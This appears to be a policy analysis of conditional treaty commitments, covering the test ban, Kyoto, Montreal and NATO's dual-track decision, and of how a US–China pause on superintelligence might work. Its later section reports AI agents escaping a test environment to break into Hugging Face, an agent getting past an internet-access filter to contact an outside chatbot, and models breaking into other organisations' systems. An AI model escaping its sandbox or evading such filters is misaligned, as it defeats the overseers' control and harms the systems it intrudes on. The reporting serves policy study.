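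Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that his country would test only if the United States did first. According to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026), the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov repeated on November 15, 2026, that Moscow was keeping its moratorium, but warned of a response to any American test. Four days later, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no concrete agreement.

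The argument over secret tests is harder to settle because the treaty has no legal force. Its monitoring network already operates, and the head of the CTBTO says it can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere. But inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect. The strict entry rule was meant to keep any country from being bound while a rival went on testing, but it has left both sides without the best way to check an accusation that could end their moratoria.

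### The Senate's condition on climate limits

On July 25, 1997, less than five months before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate limits on greenhouse gases, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel Resolution. The Senate opposed signing any agreement that set new limits for developed countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

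The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, so senators could enforce their condition by voting no. The condition conflicted with a decision governments had made in Berlin in 1995 that the coming protocol would put no new commitments on developing countries. Senators objected to this exemption in the resolution's preamble, published by GovInfo, which counts 129 countries in the exempt group, including China, India, Brazil and South Korea.

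At Kyoto, American negotiators agreed to cut emissions to 7 percent below 1990 levels, as a senator's statement in the Congressional Record (1998) notes. Developing countries accepted no such targets. The Clinton administration then tried to meet the Senate's condition. Oil & Gas Journal's *Warming issues* describes the administration's plans to have the Group of Eight and other organisations lobby developing countries, though its negotiator, Stuart Eizenstat, admitted that persuading them would be tough. Hagel did not want the government to carry out any of the Kyoto obligations before it submitted the treaty to the Senate. The government never submitted it, and President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001.

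The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* says that the United States never ratified Kyoto because the protocol violated the resolution. This probably overstates the condition's effect, because many senators also disliked the cost of the cuts, and the second half of the resolution let them object on that ground alone. The condition's wording would have made it hard to satisfy in any case. It was exact about timing but didn't specify how many developing countries had to accept limits or how strict the limits had to be. If China and India had promised to slow the growth of their emissions slightly, senators could have disagreed about whether that met the condition.

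### Russia's price for ratifying Kyoto

According to the UN treaty record, the Kyoto Protocol would take effect ninety days after two conditions were met. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, and they had to include developed countries responsible for at least 55 percent of all developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

At first, no single country could block the Kyoto Protocol. To take effect, it needed ratification by industrialized countries that together accounted for at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for 36.1 percent and Russia for 17.4 percent, so the others could reach the threshold without either one, but without both they could reach only 46.5 percent. After Bush withdrew the United States, Russia could block the protocol by itself.

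President Vladimir Putin was slow to ratify. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kyoto's Tipping Point*, he used ratification to bargain for better terms from the European Union for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The 55 percent rule gave Russia this bargaining power, even though ratifying required little of it. Russian industry had shrunk so much since the Soviet collapse that emissions were still below 1990 levels, so Russia had already made the cuts it had promised and could even hope to sell its unused allowance to other countries.

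Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in November 2004, and the protocol became binding on 128 parties on February 16, 2005, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*. That was more than seven years after the Kyoto conference, and the period for meeting targets began in 2008. IISD's *Putin signs on the dotted line* warned that Canada, which had promised a 6 percent cut, had little time left and no timeline for its plan. The European Union had made better use of the wait by opening its carbon market the month before the protocol took effect.

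A treaty on superintelligence could easily give one country the kind of leverage Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol. If the treaty required ratification by countries that together hold two thirds of the world's AI computing power, the United States would probably have a veto from the start, because American companies own so much of that power. If the United States ratified, the treaty might still need a country with a modest share to reach the threshold. That country could then demand chips or trade concessions in return for a promise that required little sacrifice.

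### Europe's offer of another ten percent

In 2007, European governments promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. The environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, presented this as an example for other developed countries to follow, according to Mongabay's *EU reaches deal on 20% emissions cuts* (2007). The governments also promised to raise the cut to 30 percent as part of a global agreement, provided that other developed countries made "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately", according to a government statement to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas 2007).

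Greenpeace responded that it made no sense to call a 30 percent cut necessary and then promise only 20, as quoted in Agence Europe's *Spring summit may choose to make targets on renewables binding*. In March 2010, after the Copenhagen climate conference had failed to produce a binding treaty, European leaders were still making the same conditional offer (European Commission, 2010). They never raised the 2020 target to 30 percent.

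Nobody outside Europe could be sure what would have triggered the larger cut. Some countries' emissions had grown so much since 1990 that a steep cut from recent levels could leave them close to the 1990 level. The offer did not specify whether such a cut would be "comparable", or which developing countries were advanced enough to count. European governments would judge whether the conditions had been met, and any that disliked the 30 percent target could say that others hadn't done enough. Other countries may also have thought an extra ten percentage points of European cuts too small a reward to change their plans. In that case, clearer wording would have made their refusal easier to see but would not have prevented it.

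### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons and related chemicals, which damage the ozone layer. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, it would take effect on January 1, 1989, if at least eleven countries or regional organisations had ratified it and a related convention was in force. Those ratifying also had to represent at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of these chemicals. If any condition was unmet on that date, the protocol would take effect ninety days after the last one was met.

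Governments met all the Montreal Protocol's conditions for entry into force on time. The treaty did not list particular states that had to ratify it, and a country could block it alone only if it consumed more than a third of the world's total of the controlled chemicals. The first obligation was also mild. From July 1989, members had to hold their consumption at or below the 1986 level (FCDO, 1990), with deeper cuts to follow. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay for ten years.

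The protocol's trade rules made staying out costly. Within a year of the protocol's taking effect, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later restrictions covered some products made with them. A company in a non-member country therefore lost customers whenever another country joined. The rules lowered the payoff for staying out while others joined, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. MIRI's proposal to deny AI chips to non-members would work the same way.

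The chemicals were also unusually easy to give up. Manufacturers were developing substitutes, and no government thought refrigerants and aerosol propellants would decide the balance of power. The protocol is therefore good evidence that a sensible start condition need not delay willing countries, but weaker evidence that trade penalties could make an unwilling great power abandon something it considers vital.

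### NATO's missiles and its offer to talk

On December 12, 1979, NATO ministers answered the Soviet Union's new SS-20 missiles with the dual-track decision. NATO (1979) announced that the United States would place 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe and at the same time offer to negotiate limits on such missiles for both sides. NATO would reconsider how many it needed "in the light of concrete results" from the talks. The ministers also decided to withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads from Europe as soon as feasible, without asking for anything in exchange.

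This reversed the ordinary start condition. If the Soviet Union refused to negotiate, NATO would deploy the missiles anyway. The communiqué gave no date, but NATO planned to deploy the first missiles in late 1983, which in practice gave the negotiators a deadline. Only the US allies that were to host the missiles could veto their deployment.

The threat did not produce a deal on time. Talks began in November 1981 but made no progress, partly because the Soviet Union wanted to count French and British weapons. According to *NATO Double-Track Decision*, the West German parliament approved the deployment in 1983, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. Reagan and Gorbachev did not sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty until December 8, 1987. Under it, both countries destroyed their land-based missiles of this type.

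Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, so the missiles were only part of the cause. But they gave the United States something to trade, which it had lacked in the talks on biological weapons.

A government could copy this design for superintelligence by offering talks and threatening to speed up its own AI development if they failed. Carrying out that threat would be much more dangerous than deploying missiles, because a country that built an uncontrollable superintelligence to gain bargaining power could not undo it, as the superpowers did when they destroyed their missiles under the INF Treaty. A threatened restriction on the rival's chips, such as Goldstein and Salib's "throttling", would at least be reversible.

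### Vetoes and vague triggers

The table shows how long it took each promise to come into effect. For the dual-track decision, the last column gives the time until the INF Treaty was signed.

| Commitment | Trigger | Who could block it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban treaty | Ratification by 44 named states | Any of the 44 | Thirty years so far |
| Byrd-Hagel | Scheduled commitments by developing countries and no serious economic harm | Developing countries, or a third of the Senate | Never met |
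| Kyoto Protocol | 55 countries and 55 percent of developed countries' 1990 emissions | Russia, after the American withdrawal | Seven years |
| EU's 30 percent | "Comparable" and "adequate" efforts | No named state; EU governments judged the result | Never met |
| Montreal Protocol | Eleven ratifications and two thirds of consumption | Anyone with over a third of consumption | Fifteen months |
| Dual-track decision | Missiles arrive unless talks reduce the need | NATO governments | Eight years |

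A reciprocal condition can fail because a named state holds a veto or because the trigger is vague. The CTBT has the first problem, since nine known governments must still act and they won't. A shorter list, or a provision letting willing countries go ahead after five years, could have limited the damage. The European offer had the second problem. No single country stood in the way, but nobody could tell when the condition had been met. A specific figure would have helped, such as an emissions cut of at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by three named countries. The Byrd-Hagel resolution had both problems, since it depended on countries that had already won an exemption and did not specify how much they had to do.

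Defenders of conditions can fairly reply that some of these commitments would not have been made without them. European governments agreed to cut emissions by 20 percent on their own, but would agree to 30 percent only if others acted too. The U.S. Senate in 1997 was very unlikely to ratify an unconditional promise to cut American emissions. If governments would otherwise have promised nothing, they lost nothing by adding a condition, and they kept a larger commitment available in case others changed their minds.

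The test ban is harder to defend this way. Russia, Britain and China might have refused to sign a treaty that could take effect without India, Israel and Pakistan, and a ban without three nuclear powers would have been worth much less. But Ramaker's plan would have protected them for five years, and any country that had ratified could then have deferred its obligations until the missing states joined. By 2013, 159 countries had ratified, more than twice the 75 he required. By then, those countries could have had working inspections among themselves, though the United States and China would still have been free to test. The countries that insisted on the strict rule never explained why five years of protection was not enough.

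Conditions can also change what others do. Kyoto's threshold gave Russia a reason to delay that it would not have had under a lower one. A government can also blame its own inaction on a country that hasn't ratified, as Russia now does with the United States over the test ban treaty. But countries can still act before a treaty takes effect. The nuclear powers stopped testing under their own moratoria while the test ban treaty was not in force. Similarly, European countries made their 20 percent cut without waiting for others to meet the conditions for the additional 10 percentage points.

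Both the Montreal Protocol and the dual-track decision attached consequences to refusal and set a date by which something would happen. The protocol also had a threshold for taking effect that willing countries could reach without persuading every reluctant one. The evidence for these features comes from only two successes, and both had other advantages. The protocol benefited from substitutes for the chemicals it restricted, and the dual-track decision benefited from Gorbachev's leadership of the Soviet Union. A treaty on superintelligence could still easily include a date and exact figures, along with a rule that lets countries that have ratified begin without the others after a few years. If China or the United States stayed out, that rule would let the treaty take effect for the other countries, but the country most likely to build superintelligence might still be free to do so.

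## How much of its lead a country would lose by stopping first

If the United States stopped training more powerful AI while China continued, the American lead would shrink every month. How soon China caught up would depend on how far behind its developers are now and how quickly they would advance without new American models to learn from. Researchers can roughly measure the current gap, but estimates of China's later progress would rest mostly on judgement because no leading country has ever stopped.

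### Measuring the lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score per model. It then uses release dates to measure how long Chinese models take to match the scores of American ones. Since 2023 this gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. A six-month halt would have been two months longer than the narrowest gap and less than half as long as the widest.

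Other estimates differ on whether the American lead is shrinking or growing. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, though its figures cover only cyber skills. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that, according to Stanford's AI Index, the American advantage in quality has largely disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts that the gap will widen to as much as nine months because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips and copy American models.

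Estimates of the American lead can differ widely even for a single Chinese model. The Chinese company Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but a joint American and British government assessment put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Release dates also don't account for models that companies keep to themselves. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, a personal estimate rather than a measurement.

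### What Chinese developers gain by following

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the leading Chinese ones, ChinaTalk reports. Past improvements from extra computing suggest that this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. The measured gap is smaller, and the institute attributes most of the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It estimates that distillation shortens China's lag by about 6.5 months, though it had little experimental evidence to work from.

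80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this benefit to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The figures fit a rule in which each doubling of computing power is worth about three and a quarter months. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, or 13 months, and four times as much is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

The result depends heavily on whose computers the researchers count. The United States has about three quarters of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 15 percent, according to War on the Rocks, a ratio of only five to one. By the same rule, a fivefold advantage would give a lead of about seven and a half months, and copying would explain almost nothing. But comparing companies is probably more useful, because a single company trains each model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic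 spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

There is good evidence that copying a stronger model helps. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model. Anthropic found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Chinese developers also save money by waiting, because they can buy training material more cheaply once American companies have finished with it.

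If the leader stopped, that shelter would gradually disappear. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to agree that copying has limits. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned his company's AI division from distilling outside models, and a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance overtake.

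However, the institute's estimate measures how far behind a developer is, not how fast it advances. A developer could be 13 months behind and still advance as fast as the leader. Suppose Chinese developers would be 13 months behind on their own, copying cuts that to 6.5 months, and their computing power keeps growing as before. After an American halt, they would catch up in 6.5 months if copying remained just as useful, or in 13 months if they had to repeat everything without American help. They would keep what they had already learned, so catching up would probably take somewhere between 6.5 and 13 months.

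### Limiting training or delaying releases

ChinaTalk considers two measures milder than a complete halt. The first is a government limit on what goes into training, such as a cap on computing power or a restriction on using AI to automate AI research. If American companies gave up half their research computing, the doubling rule suggests that their lead would eventually shrink by about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would eliminate a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

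The second measure lets companies keep building but makes them test new models for longer before release. If copying American models speeds China up by six months, and American companies hold each model back for six more months, Chinese developers must wait about six months longer for new models to copy. The real gap might then stay the same or grow.

A country would therefore lose less of its lead by delaying releases than by limiting training, but delaying releases isn't a first step toward a ban on superintelligence, because companies would go on making their systems more capable. A government could do both, using release delays to protect some of the lead it would lose by limiting training.

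American companies are already trying to stop distillers from copying their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that copying can also continue inside China, because once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's skills into its own model, others can distil that model freely. If the defences work, the American lead should grow, but a later halt would slow China less, because Chinese developers would already be working mostly on their own. Advocates of a halt therefore can't credit it with ending copying that the defences had already stopped.

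### A worked example

Suppose the United States halts with a seven-month lead. Chinese developers would catch up in seven months at full pace, or in fourteen at half pace. A six-month halt would leave the United States one month ahead in the first case and four months ahead in the second.

The starting figure may be too low if American companies have better models than those they have released. With ChinaTalk's two extra months, the lead would last nine months at full pace and 18 at half pace. But theft of the best American model could end the lead at once.

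The example also treats China's pace as fixed, although the United States can influence it. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will supply about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that on November 16, 2026, Washington announced further limits on China's access to such chips. If those limits hold, the United States would lose less of its lead by halting than past rates of progress suggest.

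Better algorithms could speed China up by getting more from the same chips. But ChinaTalk sees no good reason to expect companies with less computing power to find them faster, because they can run fewer experiments. AI that helps with AI research is a bigger problem for the example, because if it doubled the Chinese pace, a seven-month lead would last only three and a half months. Much of that research is writing software, the area where ChinaTalk thinks China has copied most and is closest to the United States.

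### A rival that slows as it catches up

A fixed pace is also unrealistic because Chinese developers could still learn from the last American models after a halt, but would have less to learn as they caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this by dividing a follower's progress into its own research, which continues, and copying, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

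In the simplest version, own research proceeds at a steady speed. Let *u* be the ratio of copying to own research when the leader halts. A lead of *L* months then lasts

*L* × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u* months.

If copying supplies half of Chinese progress, *u* is 1 and a seven-month lead lasts 9.7 months. This is well short of the fourteen months in the half-pace example because copying continues for a while after the halt. The lead would last fourteen months only if copying supplied about 80 percent of Chinese progress.

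In Gan's main example, a leader with a six-month lead stops, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up. The example does not confirm that a real leader would have a year, because Gan took the 12 months from a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Gan then calculated that, for this figure to hold, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress would have to come from copying, a share nobody has measured.

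A leader that stopped might still win after its rival caught up. In Gan's model, a follower that passes a halted leader can no longer copy it, and the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. The leader could wait three years before restarting and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. But the rival might use its temporary lead in the meantime, perhaps to attack the other country's AI projects, so a government could not safely rely on winning later.

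The timing of restraint also matters. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. A 12-month American pause at the start, spent on safety research, reduces it to 29 percent. Two measures that the AI Futures Project suggested, a monthly risk ceiling and a rule that research may use only older models, raise it to 97 and 87 percent respectively. They slow the leader late, which lets a careless follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. These figures assume that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent even with the 12-month pause.

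### The clock on an agreement

Gan then asks how long a joint halt can last if either country might secretly resume. The gap between their models stays the same during the halt, but both countries keep adding chips, so a country that starts cheating later has more computing power and needs less time to catch up. If computing power doubles every six months, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the halt, 8.6 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The other country must discover the cheating and restart its own training within that time.

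Monitoring makes cheating less attractive, but it costs money. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. A country caught in time gets 1, because the race resumes. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time makes cheating no better than complying. When there is less time to catch cheating, inspectors must find evidence faster to keep that chance at 32 percent. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

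At Gan's assumed monitoring cost, the two limits meet when a country that cheated would need 6.89 months to catch up, which Gan calls the critical window. If catching up would take less time than that, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, and at least one country would rather race. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months after 18.9 months, though this date is very sensitive to the inputs.

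| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. How the window shrinks is more informative than the dates themselves. Plan A's pause would last five years, far beyond any date in the table, so its negotiators would need much cheaper monitoring or some limit on computing power. In the model, an agreement that froze both countries' computing power would stop the window from shrinking.

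Equal countries face a harder problem, because any secret progress immediately puts the cheat ahead. An agreement between them can hold only if a cheat needs a lead of at least 6.89 months to win. It can hold for about a year if winning takes a 12-month lead, but it can't begin if six months is enough. Being tied might attract China to Plan A, but it would also make the plan harder to enforce.

### How long a first step could last

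A government planning a first step has to keep enough of its lead for what comes next. If it has a seven-month lead and wants to keep four months in reserve, it can halt for three months against a rival working at full pace, or six months against a rival working at half pace. Detecting that the rival has continued and restarting its own training runs would use up part of the reserve.

A long first step can also undermine the agreement it was meant to bring about. In Gan's example, a follower that ignores an American halt for five months is only seven months from catching up, barely more than the critical window. If China agreed to stop in the sixth month, the agreement would be too hard to enforce. A first step of two or three months would preserve more of the American lead, but it would give Chinese leaders very little time to decide.

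Waiting for China has a different drawback, which is that it uses up much of the time before AI becomes dangerous. It takes away little of the leader's time to respond, because in Gan's model, if both countries race, a leader that halted at any point would have at least 9.9 months before the follower caught up. The scenario takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and half of that progress comes in the last three months. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger also comes in those three months, so a president who waited 15 months for China to sign would have let the safer period pass.

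### Whether the lead is too small to spend

Many people draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI czar, as saying that America is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". Anthropic, which also wants to protect the lead, warns that a close contest would be destabilising. Gan's results partly support this view, since countries that are nearly level have less time to respond to cheating. A government might also want to keep its lead so that it can use it for safety research later, as in Plan C.

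Uncertainty in the estimates strengthens this argument. If the true gap is four months, a government that planned for seven could lose its lead before it noticed the mistake. Keeping too much lead in reserve is easier to correct, because the country can still halt later.

The argument is weaker against a short halt, especially while the United States controls much of China's supply of chips. Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, which 80,000 Hours finds hard to reconcile with his warning. Qian adds that several supposed Chinese advantages would matter little during a slowdown. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into better AI.

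China may also be less eager to race than Americans fear. Kyle Chan told a House committee that China's leaders aim to spread AI through industries and public services rather than to build artificial general intelligence. If he is right, China might not rush to exploit an American halt. But its companies would keep improving their models for commercial reasons, so the American lead would still shrink.

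## What AI companies and governments did in 2025 and 2026

No country has yet stopped work on superintelligence to see whether a rival would follow. The nearest recent evidence comes from AI companies, which wrote conditions about their rivals' actions into their own rules and, in 2026, held back some of their work. Like the Cold War cases, this evidence is hard to interpret. A company that paused after a security failure may not have been thinking of its rivals, and two companies that paused in the same month may have been reacting to the same scare. A company's reasons for holding back therefore matter as much as whether others followed.

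### Conditions in company rules

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. The clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

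This is a continuation condition, since OpenAI's restraint may weaken if a rival shows no restraint. But it would do little to deter a careless rival. In tit-for-tat, retaliation hurts the player who cheated. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards, the rival would lose some of the commercial advantage it had gained, but most of the added danger would fall on the public.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Someone who wanted Anthropic to pause would now have to show both that its model was dangerous and that the company was well ahead. That lead is hard to judge when competitors keep their best models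 private.

In June, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company said it would probably slow or temporarily halt its work if its closest competitors did so too and each could check on the others. This is a tentative start condition. Anthropic thought a pause by one company would change who was in front without creating the wider deliberation that the world lacked. It also said a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. It acknowledged that no institution yet had the authority and skill to decide when a model is too dangerous to build.

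Altman and Hassabis have also said that they would stop if others did. Three of the leading companies had now expressed some willingness to stop together, but no joint pause followed. Each could point to Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers, which had made no similar promise, and none had a way to check on the others. A start condition makes this kind of waiting likely.

### What antitrust law allows

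An agreement among AI companies to stop developing and releasing models could also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they ordinarily rule against agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons for them, and a joint halt could count as one.

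A company that pauses alone raises little antitrust concern because it has made no agreement. Felstead sees more risk if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, and the most risk if the companies sign a formal agreement with one another. The terms that would make the pause trustworthy, such as duties to notify competitors and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Safety might not be a sufficient defence, because the Supreme Court once rejected a similar defence from an engineering association, which had argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

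Irving's version, in which a company pauses alone and publicly invites others to join, is probably closer to a lone pause, but a plaintiff might argue that rivals who accepted the invitation had made an agreement without signing one. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Until Congress does, a company's lawyers have less reason to object to a first step than to a mutual pledge, though Felstead agrees with Anthropic that a company pausing alone would accomplish little.

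### Pauses after security failures

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On August 18, the company announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*.

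OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. It said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. AP instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On either account, OpenAI made resuming conditional on its own safeguards, not on what its rivals did.

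Anthropic disclosed on August 31, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, that it had halted some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The company had its own reason to stop, because its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, though the timing of the disclosure could make the pause look like a response to OpenAI.

These pauses show that a leading company can interrupt important training for weeks. They are much weaker evidence on whether one company's pause leads others to pause, because each company was repairing its own faults and neither asked its competitors to join. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, which would have meant pausing without waiting for an incident of its own.

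### An invitation that a rival accepted

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language.

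Amodei nevertheless took one step alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, he wrote that he wanted to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

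He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who would check safety practices and report incidents. Government supervisors already work inside banks in a similar way. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed immediately to admitting evaluators, whether or not its competitors did the same, but the measures that would slow AI development depended on others joining.

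Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*), and pledged that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a rival accepting a public invitation to follow. But the step required little sacrifice, because evaluators may embarrass a company or learn its secrets but don't stop it from training a model. As CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes, AI companies were promoting outside evaluators as a way to make development safer without slowing it down.

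### Whether the companies kept their promises

Anthropic announced its first arrangement 33 days later, on October 15. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, received office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings about risks, but it could require narrow redactions. METR could publicly criticise these redactions as long as it did not reveal the redacted content.

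Other evaluators worked under tighter limits. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, reviewed one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needed the company's approval to publish. According to CNA, Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, just over two months after Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team would investigate whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them, and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. Apollo may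 publicly explain the limits on its work.

The limits on the assessors' access are considerable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacted Apollo, its staff had to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

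In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's pledge. He later wrote that neither company was giving evaluators the full access that "employee-like" implies, partly to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic seems to have come closer, at least with METR.

OpenAI had reasons besides Anthropic's example to admit outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under a White House accord, and that California had just sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Altman's quick reply suggests that Anthropic's invitation influenced the promise, but it is less clear how much the invitation influenced what OpenAI did.

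### A six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, which asked for legislation and disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier system from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on model capabilities and computing to safety projects. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft.

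This comes closer to a unilateral first step than the summer's pauses do. Amodei said Anthropic's voluntary actions demonstrated its belief in the principles he wanted legislators to adopt. But he announced the delay after it had begun, so rivals had little time to respond before it was due to end. Under Osgood's rules, Anthropic would have announced the delay beforehand and invited rivals to do something similar. No competitor seems to have matched it in the first few days, but that is too little time to conclude that they refused.

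The delay was also small compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. On November 5, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports this estimate and adds that METR's researchers were uncertain about it and that Anthropic's redactions limited what they could publish. If a company working at double speed made no progress for six weeks, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it used to. Anthropic would lose less than six weeks of progress, since it could keep improving its existing models.

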